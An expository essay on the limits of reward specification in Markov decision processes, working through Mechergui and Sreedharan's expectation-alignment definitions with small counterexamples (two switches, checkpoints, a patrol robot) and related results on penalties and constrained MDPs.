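# When no reward function can meet human expectations: the limits of reward specification

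## What it means for a reward function to meet human expectations

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step of an agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning and automated planning, a person writes a reward function to get an agent to do something, and the agent searches for the behaviour that collects the highest total. Choosing the numbers is called reward specification. It often goes wrong, and researchers call the reward misspecified when the agent collects a high total by doing something the person did not want. The usual remedy is to look for a better reward function, which assumes that a better one exists and that the person would accept it as better on seeing it. In some decision problems, including very small ones, one or the other of these assumptions is false.

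Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give definitions precise enough to distinguish cases where no reward function can meet human expectations from ordinary mistakes. They knew of no earlier work that clearly defined a misspecified objective or a successful repair of one. In their account, a person writing a reward function already has in mind what the robot should bring about, and picks numbers they believe will lead to it. That person may be wrong about what the robot can do, what its actions lead to, or how it chooses them.

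### The decision problem

The definitions use the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a transition function (which gives the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ (at least 0 and less than 1). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

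Suppose a robot is in a hall with a door at the far end. The four states are hall, puddle, mat and door. In the hall, the robot can wait and stay there, go straight on into the puddle, or go round onto the mat. From the puddle or the mat, every action takes it to the door, where it stays permanently. The reward function depends only on the state and gives 1 for each step at the door and 0 elsewhere.

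A policy is a rule for choosing the robot's action in each state. If the policy is deterministic, the robot always takes the same action in the same state, whereas a stochastic policy has it choose at random with fixed probabilities. In this example, only the robot's choice in the hall matters.

The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts at step 0 and sets off at once reaches the door at step 2 and collects 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 8.1. The total is the same whether it goes through the puddle or over the mat. A robot that waits forever collects 0. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards, and there can be several. Here both routes are optimal, and so is any policy that chooses between them at random. If the route over the mat took one more step, it would yield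 only 7.29, and an optimal robot would always go through the puddle.

Mechergui and Sreedharan use "domain" to mean everything in the decision problem except the reward. The distinction matters because the human writes the reward but only has beliefs about the domain.

### Occupancy frequency

To say what the human wants from the robot, one needs a measure of where a policy takes it. The occupancy frequency of a state is the discounted share of time that the policy spends there:

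x(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the robot is in state s at step t)

Cevher (2025), in *Lecture 3*, a set of slides from a reinforcement learning course at EPFL, defines occupancy frequency this way for pairs of a state and an action; adding up over the actions gives the frequency for the state. If the process stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, a state's occupancy frequency is the probability that the robot is there when the process stops. In the hall example, with γ = 0.9, the frequencies are as follows.

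| What the robot does in the hall | Hall | Puddle | Mat | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for ever | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes straight on | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Goes round | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Tosses a fair coin between the two ways | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.81 |

Each row adds up to 1. To get a policy's value, each share in its row is multiplied by the reward for that state, and the sum of these products is divided by 1 − γ. For going round, this gives 0.81 × 1 / 0.1 = 8.1, as before. A reward function is therefore a set of weights on occupancy frequencies. The two ways to the door have the same value because the weights on the puddle and the mat are both 0.

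Since value is a weighted sum of occupancies, an optimal policy can be found with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of variables under constraints on other weighted sums of them. The variables here are the nonnegative occupancies x(s, a). Each state has one constraint, which requires its occupancy x(s) to equal the amount that starts there plus γ times the amount that flows in from all states, including itself. Any solution can be turned into a policy in which the robot takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / x(s). If x(s) is 0, the robot never reaches s, so any action can be assigned there.

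The linear program in *Expectation Alignment* is inconsistent in scale. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the starting state a weight of 1 in the constraint. Summing the constraints over all states gives X = 1 + γX for the total occupancy X, so X = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. But they define an occupancy frequency as a number between 0 and 1 and compare it with limits in the same range. Cevher gives the starting state a weight of 1 − γ instead, which makes the total 1. Both conventions are common. *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019) explicitly constrains the total to 1/(1 − γ), and *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) warns that a quantity with this total is not a probability measure.

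Multiplying every occupancy by 1 − γ before comparing it with a limit repairs the slip. Without that step, the comparison can give absurd results. For example, if the robot must spend at least half its time in the hall, a robot that leaves after one step would pass because its unscaled hall occupancy is 1, even though its actual share is 0.1. The slip does not affect limits of exactly zero, because scaling zero leaves it zero, and the algorithm that Mechergui and Sreedharan later test has only zero limits.

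They also suggest reading occupancy frequency as the steady-state probability of a policy, the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. That is wrong for discounted problems, as *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* makes explicit. Discounting gives early steps more weight than late ones. The robot that sets off for the door never returns to the hall, so its long-run share of time there is 0, but its occupancy frequency there is 0.1.

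### Why start from expectations

Mechergui and Sreedharan distinguish the task a person has in mind from the reward function used to convey it. They follow *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which imagines Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent who is to carry it out. The task might be, for instance, a set of policies that Alice finds acceptable, and reward is only a means of conveying it to Bob. Much earlier work instead assumes a "true" reward in the human's head and calls a reward misspecified when it differs from that one. Separating the task from the reward lets us ask whether any reward function can convey the task, a question that makes no sense if the reward is the task.

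There is a further reason when the human misunderstands the robot. They can write a reward that would produce exactly the right behaviour if the world were as they believe it to be. To them it is the true reward, and seeing the robot's actual behaviour does not make it wrong under their beliefs. An expectation such as "stay out of the puddle" means the same whether or not they know where the puddle is. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that expectations carry over from the human's model of the task to the robot's, but that rewards in general do not.

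This assumes that the human's states correspond to the robot's. Mechergui and Sreedharan give both the same states and starting state, but add that the framework still works if every robot state corresponds to some human state and every human state has at least one robot counterpart. If the human's picture has no state for "wet floor", the human has no expectation about wet floors to carry over.

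### The six definitions

Definition 1 introduces the expectation set. Each expectation in it has three parts: a set of states, a relation (<, >, ≤, ≥ or =), and a limit k between 0 and 1. It restricts the total occupancy frequency of those states. "Never enter the puddle, do reach the door" becomes a set of two expectations:

- ⟨{puddle}, =, 0⟩
- ⟨{door}, >, 0⟩

Mechergui and Sreedharan choose this form because it extends the idea of a goal, and they point to psychological evidence that people make decisions in terms of goals. The form can also express a ban on side effects, by setting a limit of zero on how often the robot is in the states to avoid. It can express a requirement to visit places in a certain order if each state also records which places the robot has already visited. The claim is only that this form can express what people want when that concerns how often the robot is in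 which states, not that people think in inequalities.

Expectations of this form are easy to set too low. A robot that stays in the hall and at each step has a 1% chance of setting off round the puddle meets both expectations, with a door share of about 0.074. Someone who wants the robot to set off promptly would have to ask for more, say a door share of at least 0.8. Going round at once meets that limit with a share of 0.81, but this figure depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.8, the same route gives a share of 0.64, and no policy can do better. The framework allows the human and the robot to have different discount factors, so a numerical limit that is modest under one can be impossible under the other.

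Under Definition 2, a policy satisfies an expectation in a given domain if its occupancy frequencies in that domain, summed over the states in question, satisfy the expectation's relation. The domain matters because the human and the robot may have different ones. The robot plans in the robot domain, which is treated here as correct. The human domain is what the human believes the robot domain to be. Suppose the human thinks that the floor straight ahead is dry, so that going straight on leads to the mat, just as going round does. In the human domain, going straight on has a puddle share of 0 and a door share of 0.81, so it satisfies both expectations. In the robot domain, the same policy has a puddle share of 0.09 and breaks one of them.

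In Definition 3, a planning function takes a domain and a reward function and returns the set of policies that the human thinks the robot might choose. Mechergui and Sreedharan leave the form of this function open, so it could represent a human who predicts badly, but for most of the paper they let it return all the optimal policies. Their definition of a policy covers only deterministic ones, although their linear program also has stochastic solutions. This difference affects which expectations can be met. For example, the coin-tossing robot meets the unusual expectation that the puddle share be exactly 0.045, which no deterministic policy meets.

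Definition 4 formalizes what it takes for a reward to look right to its author. A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy that the planning function returns, for the human domain and that reward, satisfies the whole expectation set in the human domain. The earlier reward of 1 per step at the door is human-sufficient, because its optimal policies in the human domain go straight on, go round, or mix the two, and all of them keep the robot dry and get it to the door. A reward of 0 everywhere is not human-sufficient, because the human can see that waiting forever would be as good as anything else. Mechergui and Sreedharan also allow the planning function to return the empty set, for a human who has no idea what the robot might do. Every reward is then human-sufficient by the letter of the definition, so any sensible application has to exclude that case.

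Under Definition 5, a human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the robot domain breaks an expectation there. The door reward is misspecified because one of its optimal policies goes straight through the puddle. Going round the puddle is equally optimal, but the reward remains misspecified even if the robot happens to do that. This definition is strict, but a designer who has to rely on the reward can hardly count on the robot choosing the right policy when several are optimal.

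This definition applies only to rewards that pass the human's own check, so a reward that the human would reject does not count as misspecified, however badly the robot would behave under it. A reward can also be misspecified when good behaviour is impossible. If the door in the robot domain is locked and the human doesn't know, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified, even though changing the reward values could not open the door.

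Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that for some pairs of domains every human-sufficient reward is misspecified, even where the robot could do what the human wants. Their conclusion that one can no longer speak of a true reward function holds for the pairs in the proof and others like them, but not in general. In the hall, for example, the door reward with a penalty for the puddle works in both domains.

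Definition 6 calls a policy expectation-aligned if it satisfies the whole expectation set in the robot domain. The robot's task is to find such a policy, or to recognise that none exists, rather than to seek the highest total reward. The definition mentions the human's reward function, but the condition doesn't depend on it, so an expectation-aligned policy may score badly. For example, the dawdling robot with its 1% chance of setting off is expectation-aligned, but its value under the door reward is about 0.74, when 8.1 was possible.

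### Why the human does not hand over the expectation set

If the robot had the expectation set, it could do without the reward altogether: it would add the expectations to its linear program as constraints and solve. Mechergui and Sreedharan give two reasons why people write rewards all the same. One is length. A few lines of code can define a reward over a huge or infinite number of states, whereas a list of expectations may have to go through them one at a time. I find it hard to see this as more than a matter of notation, 

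since "no wet floor anywhere" is a short expectation that covers any number of states. The other reason weighs more. The full set includes states that the human believes the robot cannot reach, and people do not think to mention what they believe impossible; Mechergui and Sreedharan's example is a robot that jumps onto a table. But the same gap affects the reward. A human who thinks the floor ahead is dry will leave the puddle out of a list of expectations and out of the reward function alike.

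So the robot has to work out the human's expectations from the reward it received. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose an algorithm that does this partly by inference and partly by asking the human about particular states.

### Where the framework came from

The idea of giving the robot a model of the human's mistaken model comes from research on explaining robot behaviour. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, describe a robot that has to darken a room. If it cannot move about easily, its most efficient plan may be to break the light bulbs, which would surprise people who do not know about its limitation. Their robot weighs the efficiency of a plan against its distance from the plan that people would expect. A robot could also keep the surprising plan and correct the human's beliefs. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati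 (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, treat conforming and explaining as two uses of the same mental model. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Goal Alignment* (2023), the robot uses the differences between its own model and the human's to reconstruct what the human had expected, rather than to explain its choice. That paper dealt with goals in a deterministic world, and *Expectation Alignment* extends the approach to rewards and chance.

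### Four questions

These definitions separate the claim that "the reward does not work" into four questions, to be answered in order. If the answer to any of the first three is no, the answers to the questions after it are already determined.

1. Does any policy in the robot domain meet the expectations? In the hall, going round does. With the door locked, none would, and the choice of reward would be beside the point.

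2. Is there a reward whose every optimal policy in the robot domain meets them? Give 1 for each step at the door and −1 for each step in the puddle. Going straight on is now worth 8.1 − 0.9 = 7.2 and going round is still worth 8.1, so every optimal policy goes round. The size of the penalty can matter: if the way round took one step more and were worth 7.29, a penalty of 0.5 would leave going straight on ahead, at 7.65.

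3. Is there such a reward that is also human-sufficient? The same one is. In the human domain nothing the robot does in the hall leads to the puddle, so the penalty never comes into play, and all the policies the human anticipates reach the door with dry wheels.

4. Would the human write it? Probably not. Someone who believes that the robot cannot get into the puddle has no reason to put a price on it, and the plain door reward looks just as good to them. No calculation on the two domains can settle this question, because the answer depends on what people notice and how they go about writing rewards.

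## Two switches whose effects the human has reversed

In the hall, the door reward with a penalty for the puddle worked in both domains. According to Theorem 1 of *Expectation Alignment*, such a reward does not always exist, because for some combinations of human domain, robot domain and expectation set, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. Mechergui and Sreedharan add that this holds even if the human anticipates only some of the optimal policies. They prove the theorem with a three-state example.

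### The example and its proof

A robot stands in front of two switches. One takes it to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe end state, and it can no longer act in either. The human wants the robot to reach the safe state (occupancy above 0) and avoid the unsafe one (occupancy exactly 0), but mistakes each switch for the other.

| | Human domain | Robot domain |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 leads to | safe state | unsafe state |
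| Switch 2 leads to | unsafe state | safe state |

The reward function depends on the state and the action. The robot acts only once, so just two rewards matter, r₁ for pressing switch 1 and r₂ for pressing switch 2.

The reward is human-sufficient only if every optimal policy in the human domain presses switch 1, which requires r₁ > r₂. It avoids being misspecified only if every optimal policy in the robot domain presses switch 2, which requires r₂ > r₁. No reward can meet both conditions. A reward with r₂ > r₁ would lead the robot to the safe state, but the human would expect that reward to lead it to the unsafe state.

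A tie does not help. Suppose r₁ = r₂ and the human, for whatever reason, expects the robot to press switch 1. The reward is then human-sufficient, because the only policy the human anticipates is a good one. But both switches are optimal for the robot, so it may press switch 1 and end up in the unsafe state, which is enough to make the reward misspecified. In general, a human who anticipates only some of the optimal policies needs r₁ to be at least r₂, while the robot still needs r₂ to be strictly greater. (As before, this leaves aside a human who anticipates no policy at all.)

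### Rewarding the end states

The proof requires that the end states carry no reward, a condition that Mechergui and Sreedharan do not examine. The objection, penalty calculation and checkpoint examples below are not in their paper.

Suppose the reward function can give 1 for each step in the safe state and 0 everywhere else. The best policy then presses switch 1 in the human domain and switch 2 in the robot domain. With a discount factor of 0.9, the right switch is worth 9 in either domain and the wrong one is worth 0. This reward is human-sufficient and not misspecified, even though the human still has the switches' effects reversed. A single reward for the step into the safe state would also work, if the reward can depend on where a step ends.

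The example rules out such rewards only because the robot cannot act in the end states, so there are no state-action pairs to reward there. In the main formulation of *Expectation Alignment*, however, every action is available in every state. Restricting the actions is optional, and a footnote introduces it with this example in mind. The restriction also conflicts with the definition of occupancy frequency. Under that definition, a state without actions would have an occupancy of 0, so no policy could meet the expectation of reaching the safe state. The simplest repair is to give each end state one idle action and fix its reward at 0. The proof is then sound, but only for reward functions that cannot reward the outcome the human cares about. In their own experiments, Mechergui and Sreedharan use rewards that depend only on the state, and a reward of this kind solves the two-switch problem.

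For one common kind of expectation set, there is no example where rewards on states fail to meet the human's expectations, so the theorem can't be extended to those rewards for such sets.

### A large enough penalty

Suppose the human wants the robot to reach a single goal state and never enter certain forbidden states. Let the reward function give 1 for each step at the goal, −M for each step in a forbidden state, and 0 elsewhere. If some policy meets these expectations in a domain, a large enough M ensures that every optimal policy meets them.

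To see why, multiply a policy's value by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted sum of occupancy frequencies:

score = x(goal) − M · x(forbidden)

A finite domain has finitely many deterministic policies. Among those that enter a forbidden state at all, one has the smallest forbidden occupancy; call that number δ, and choose M greater than 1/δ. (If no policy enters a forbidden state, any M will do.) There are three cases:

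- A deterministic policy that risks entering a forbidden state scores at most 1 − Mδ, which is below 0.
- One that avoids the forbidden states but never reaches the goal scores exactly 0.
- One that avoids them and reaches the goal with some probability scores above 0.

Some policy meets the expectations, so the highest possible score is above 0. A Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, and by the list above, every such policy avoids the forbidden states and reaches the goal. A stochastic optimal policy also meets the expectations, because its occupancies are a weighted average of those of deterministic optimal policies.

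The argument applies separately to the human domain and the robot domain. If M exceeds both thresholds, the same reward is human-sufficient and not misspecified, however wrong the human is about what the robot's actions do. So no example with one goal and some forbidden states can prove Theorem 1, unless the reward function is not allowed to reward states.

The penalty M sometimes has to be large. For example, a short cut might lead to the goal in one step with probability 0.99 and into a pit with probability 0.01, where the pit is an absorbing forbidden state (one that the robot never leaves). With a discount factor of 0.9, the occupancy of the pit is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the guarantee holds for any M above 1/0.009, or about 111. A smaller M can be enough. If a safe detour reaches the goal in two steps, any M above 9 makes the detour better. If it takes 20 steps, M has to exceed about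 85.

Researchers in control and reinforcement learning have proved similar results. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that in deterministic systems, any large enough finite penalty for failure makes every optimal controller safe and also optimal among the safe ones, provided that failure happens within some time limit T once it has become unavoidable. The penalty needed depends on the rewards, the discount factor γ and T. It contains the factor 1/γᵀ, which for a T of 20 steps is about 8 when γ is 0.9 and more than a million when γ is 0.5. A short-sighted robot therefore needs an enormous penalty to make it avoid a distant failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) has a similar lemma, in which a robot can't leave an unsafe state and receives a penalty C at every step there. C has to be large enough that the best total reward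 after an unsafe action is lower than the worst total available to a robot that stays safe.

### Where the penalty argument stops

The argument assumes that the robot can meet the expectations. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a case where it can't. One action takes the robot through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The other traps the robot in a bad state for ever with probability p, and otherwise reaches the goal without touching one. The designer wants the robot to maximise its chance of reaching the goal without touching a bad state, so the second action is always right. Let the discount factor be 0.8, the reward for reaching the goal 1 and the penalty for each step in a bad state r. The first action is worth 0.64 − 0.8r. With p = 0.1, the second is worth 0.576 − 0.4r, which is better when r exceeds 0.16.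 With p = 0.3, it is worth 0.448 − 1.2r, which is worse for every penalty, because it starts lower and falls faster as r rises.

In the terms used here, an expectation of zero time in bad states has no solution in this domain, so no reward function could produce a policy that meets it. Littman and colleagues instead want to maximize the chance of avoiding the bad states. They do this by adding a bit of memory to the state, so that the robot is penalized for its first contact with a bad state but not for later ones.

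When the robot can meet the expectations, a more practical difficulty is that the right M depends on the robot domain, which the human may not know. For any fixed M, some risk is small enough to be worth taking. A penalty of 112 is enough for a 1% chance of falling into the pit, but if the chance is only 1 in 2,000 and the safe detour takes two steps, the short cut is better again. The robot then takes it, although the human asked for no risk at all.

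*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for the task of maximising the probability of reaching a goal. It describes a set of states and actions for which no discounted reward function works under all transition probabilities, even if the reward may depend on the whole history. One action leads quickly to either the goal or a dead end, while the other always reaches the goal but may take very long. If the delay is long enough, discounting makes the certain route worth less. The researchers say the proof adapts easily to the task of staying safe.

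This is consistent with the penalty argument, because a sufficient M exists once both domains are fixed. If the human has to fix M first, there is a robot domain for which it is insufficient. The human could choose a very large M, since in theory a larger penalty does no harm, but Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make learning agents explore poorly and can cause numerical problems. They also show that penalties fail in general when the designer allows a small, non-zero risk, because the best policy may then have to choose actions at random in exact proportions.

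### Two checkpoints in the wrong order

The penalty argument also depends on there being a single goal. With two places to visit, rewards on states alone can fail even if nothing is forbidden or left to chance.

Suppose the human wants the robot to visit two checkpoints, C1 and C2. They believe that the robot comes to C1 first and that C2 is the end of the line. In the robot domain, the order is reversed. At the first checkpoint, the robot can stay or move on; at the last one, it can only stay. Let each step at C1 earn r₁ and each step at C2 earn r₂, with nothing for the starting state. For r₁ = 1, r₂ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

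| | Stays at the first checkpoint | Moves on to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Human domain (C1 first) | 9 | 17.1 |
| Robot domain (C2 first) | 18 | 9.9 |

The human expects the robot to visit both checkpoints, but the actual robot goes to C2, where the reward is higher, and stays there. Changing the reward values doesn't fix this. Moving on at once instead of staying changes the total by 8.1 × (r₂ − r₁) in the human domain and by 8.1 × (r₁ − r₂) in the robot domain. Moving on is therefore better in the human domain only if r₂ is above r₁, and in the robot domain only if r₁ is above r₂, so it can't be better in both. If the two rewards are equal, staying is as good as moving on, and the robot may never visit the other checkpoint.

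This is the same contradiction as with the switches, but rewarding the end state no longer removes it because the end checkpoint differs between the two domains. A reward on whole transitions does. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for crossing from either checkpoint to the other and 0 for anything else, crossing at once is worth 0.9, crossing later is worth less and never crossing is worth 0. Every optimal policy in each domain therefore visits both checkpoints.

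This repair also fails after a small change to the layout that puts a hub between the checkpoints. Every action from C1 or C2 leads to the hub, where the robot chooses which checkpoint to go to next. The human believes that the first step from the starting state leads to C1, but it leads to C2. The two domains are the same in every other respect, including the discount factor.

A deterministic policy makes the same choice every time the robot is at the hub. In the human domain, the robot has already been to C1, so it has to choose C2 to complete the task. In the robot domain, it has already been to C2 and has to choose C1. The round trip from the hub to C1 and back has the same steps in both domains, so it is worth the same in both, and so is the round trip to C2. However, the trip to C2 has to be worth more in the human domain, and the trip to C1 has to be worth more in the robot domain.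 No reward function can do both, whether it depends on the state, on the state and action, or on the whole transition. A tie also fails, because always going back to the first checkpoint would then be optimal too.

The hub example therefore proves Theorem 1 without restricting which steps may carry a reward. The reward function fails here because the state at the hub doesn't record where the robot has been. If each state also records which checkpoints the robot has visited, "has visited both" becomes a single goal. A reward of 1 for each step after both visits then sends the robot to C2 in the human domain and to C1 in the robot domain.

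### One task in several environments

Abel and colleagues had reached a similar result three years earlier from a different starting point. In their story, Alice may have to write one reward function for several environments that share states and actions. Her task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function realises the task in an environment if all the acceptable policies are optimal there and all other deterministic policies are worse. They prove (Theorem 4.7) that Alice's task can be realisable in each environment separately even when no single reward function realises it in all of them.

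The proof uses two environments with three states: a starting state and two others, s₁ and s₂. Whatever the agent does at the start, it moves to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. After that it has two actions. In the first environment, a₁ keeps it where it is and a₂ switches it between s₁ and s₂. In the second environment, a₂ keeps it where it is and a₁ switches it. A policy is acceptable if it takes a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂.

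In the first environment, an agent with such a policy ends up in s₁ and stays there. A reward of 1 in s₁ and −1 in s₂ realises the task because, with a discount factor of 0.95, the acceptable policies are worth 18.05 and no other deterministic policy is worth more than 0. In the second environment, the same policies take the agent to s₂ and keep it there, so the rewards must be swapped. No reward function on states works for both, because s₁ must be worth more than s₂ in one environment and less in the other.

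The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards on state-action pairs and on whole transitions, but they give no example. Their own pair of environments is not one, because a reward of 1 for taking a₁ in s₁ or a₂ in s₂ realises the task in both. Rewards on actions succeed there, where rewards on states fail, because Alice's task is about which actions the agent takes. The reverse holds for the two switches, because the human cares about which state the robot reaches. The hub does not confirm their suspicion either, because the acceptable policies there differ between the two domains, whereas Alice's are the same everywhere.

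Some reward functions work in many environments, so Abel and colleagues' reading of the theorem, that Alice must know precisely which environment Bob will be in, is too strong as a general rule. Their Proposition 4.6 provides an algorithm that takes a task and a finite list of environments, and either finds one reward function that realises the task in all of them or establishes that none exists. The algorithm treats the rewards as unknown numbers. A policy's value is a weighted sum of those numbers, so requiring one policy's value to exceed another's by at least ε gives a linear constraint. The algorithm combines the constraints from all the environments in one linear program and looks for a solution with ε above 0.

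For the two switches, the pooled constraints are r₁ − r₂ ≥ ε from the human domain and r₂ − r₁ ≥ ε from the robot domain. Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so no solution has a positive ε.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size. That guarantee does not carry over directly to expectation sets. Abel and colleagues assume that Alice supplies a list of acceptable policies, and they require every policy on the list to be optimal. An expectation set only requires every optimal policy to be acceptable, so one would have to try different acceptable policies as the best one in each domain. The number of acceptable policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, but this is not a problem for examples as small as the ones here.

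### The "true" reward function

Mechergui and Sreedharan also take Theorem 1 to rule out methods such as inverse reward design. That method treats the written reward as evidence about an intended reward and tries to recover one that applies in both the environment the designer had in mind and the actual one.

The theorem supports a weaker claim than this, since it concerns only some pairs of domains. With one goal and some forbidden states, a shared reward always exists if the robot can meet the expectations in each domain and the reward may depend on the state. So a method that looks for a single reward cannot be guaranteed to succeed in every case, but a suitable reward may well exist in a particular case. The two-switch example is weak evidence against such methods, because a person who could reward end states would probably simply give the safe state a reward of 1, and their confusion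 about the switches would then do no harm.

Even when a shared reward exists, calling it the true one is odd. In the example with the pit, penalties of 112 and 1,000 both produce the behaviour the human wants, and the human's expectations favour neither. The human wants the robot to reach the goal and stay out of the pit, and has no view on how many steps at the goal would make up for a step in the pit.

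The human's wishes can be consistent and expressible in numbers even when the theorem applies. In the hub example, a complete run could score 1 if the robot visits both checkpoints and 0 otherwise. That score is correct in both domains, and the human would recognise it as correct. But it cannot be broken down into fixed rewards for single steps unless the state records where the robot has been. Whether a "true" reward function exists therefore depends partly on what information it can use, and the person who writes the reward does not always get to decide that.

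## A patrol that must divide its time between two rooms

In the examples so far, the human was wrong about the domain. A reward function can also fail when the human and the robot agree about everything. Suppose a robot patrols two rooms, A and B. It starts in A, and at each step it either stays put or switches rooms. Both actions always work, and the discount factor is 0.9. The human knows all this and correctly expects the robot to follow an optimal policy.

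Deterministic policies allow only three behaviours. The last column gives the discounted share of steps on which the robot switches.

| What the robot does | Room A | Room B | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays in A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches once and stays in B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alternates | 0.526 | 0.474 | 1 |

An alternating robot is in A at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so its share there is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.526. This is slightly more than half because the robot starts in A and earlier steps have more weight.

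### At least 40% in each room

Suppose the human wants the robot to spend at least 40% of its time in each room. Of the three deterministic behaviours, only alternating meets this expectation, and no reward that depends on the room alone can guarantee it. Let each step in A earn r_A and each step in B earn r_B. Since the two shares add up to 1, a policy's value times 1 − γ is

score = r_B + (r_A − r_B) · x(A)

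If r_A is higher, the robot does best with the largest possible share in A, so it never leaves. If r_B is higher, it does best with the smallest possible share in A, so it moves to B and stays there. If the rewards are equal, every policy has the same score, so the robot may do anything. Alternating is never the only best policy because its shares are a weighted average of the shares from the other two behaviours.

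A reward of 1 for each switch solves the problem. Alternating is then worth 10, switching once is worth 1 and staying is worth 0. The human can work this out as well as the robot can, so the reward is human-sufficient and not misspecified.

It works only because alternating happens to meet the expectation. With a discount factor of 0.65, an alternating robot would have shares of 0.606 and 0.394, and the smaller share would fall just below the 40% minimum. The other two behaviours would also fail to meet it.

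### Exactly half in each room

Now suppose the human wants the robot to spend exactly half its time in each room. No deterministic policy achieves this, but a stochastic one does if the robot always leaves A and leaves B with probability 8/9. To check, the share of time in A must equal the weight of the starting step plus 0.9 times the flow into A, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 8/9 × 0.5 = 0.5. Any policy gives equal shares if its probability of leaving A exceeds its probability of leaving B by 1/9, so the robot could also leave A with probability 1/9 at each step and then stay in B.

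No fixed reward function guarantees an equal split. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) restates the standard result that every reward function has at least one optimal deterministic policy, and here no deterministic policy splits the time equally. A reward of 1 for every step, for example, makes every equal-split policy optimal, but it makes all the other policies optimal too.

### Which expectations a reward can guarantee

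The two patrols illustrate a general rule, which Mechergui and Sreedharan do not state but which follows from standard facts. The rule applies to a single known domain with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends on the state and the action. In such a domain, there is a reward whose optimal policies all meet the expectation set if and only if some deterministic policy meets it.

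One direction repeats the argument about the equal split: if all the optimal policies meet the expectations, so does the deterministic one among them.

For the other direction, suppose a deterministic policy d meets the expectations. A reward function can give the robot 1 whenever it takes the action d takes in its current state, and 0 otherwise. Policy d then earns 1 at every step, and no policy can earn more. Any policy that ties with d must take the same action as d in every state it reaches, so it has the same occupancy frequencies as d and meets the same expectations.

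Geometrically, the possible occupancy frequencies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are deterministic policies. Plotting each patrol policy by its share in A (horizontally) and its share of switching (vertically) gives a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.526, 1). A reward function corresponds to a direction, and the optimal policies are the points of the triangle furthest in that direction, which can be a single corner, a whole edge or, if all policies tie, the whole triangle. A reward for switching points straight up, and alternating is the highest point. A reward on rooms can only point left or right, and alternating is at neither end. The policies with an equal split form a vertical line that crosses the triangle without touching a corner.

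Rewards on whole transitions do not extend the rule, because in a single domain, replacing such a reward with its average over the possible next states does not change the value of any policy. Such rewards helped with the two checkpoints because one reward had to work in two domains, as in Theorem 1.

Mechergui and Sreedharan remark that occupancy frequencies and Markov reward functions have parallel expressive power. The rule supports this when policies are deterministic, there is a single domain, and rewards depend on state-action pairs. In that case, for anything the robot can achieve, some reward function guarantees it. The remark is wrong if the robot may also choose actions at random or, as the 40% patrol shows, if the reward depends only on the state.

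Much looser expectations than an exact half can have the same problem. Suppose the robot starts at a charger between the two rooms and must return there after each visit. The human only wants it to visit both rooms at some point. A robot that tosses a coin at the charger will do so, whereas a deterministic policy sends it to the same room every time. By the rule, no reward on these states and actions guarantees the visits. Recording the last visit in the state fixes this, as with the hub between the checkpoints.

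The rule is little help in finding a useful reward. The reward in the proof encodes a complete policy, and a human who could write that would not need the robot to plan. Even finding out whether a suitable reward exists can be hard. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, presents a proof by Eugene Feinberg that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

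The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a map of N places joined by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every place exactly once. A robot with a deterministic policy either returns to its starting place every m steps, for some fixed m, or never returns. If it returns, its discounted share of time there is (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵐ), which is different for every m. With γ = 0.5 and three places, a share of exactly 4/7 therefore means that the robot returns every three steps and so visits all three places. Requiring exactly that share gives an expectation set with a single element. Together with the rule, the proof implies that it is NP-hard to decide whether a reward function can guarantee a given expectation set. If stochastic policies are allowed, a linear program is enough to decide whether any policy meets the set.

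### Constraints and their price

If no single reward works, the human can keep the requirements separate. In a constrained Markov decision process, the robot maximises one reward while keeping its totals under other rewards above given thresholds. Limits on occupancy frequencies are constraints of this kind. The best policy may have to be stochastic, but Szepesvári notes that with n constraints it never needs to randomise in more than n states. The patrol with an equal split has one constraint, and randomising in B alone is enough. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) describes the same contrast for repeated one-step decisions, where a deterministic choice is best without constraints but satisfying them may require a random one.

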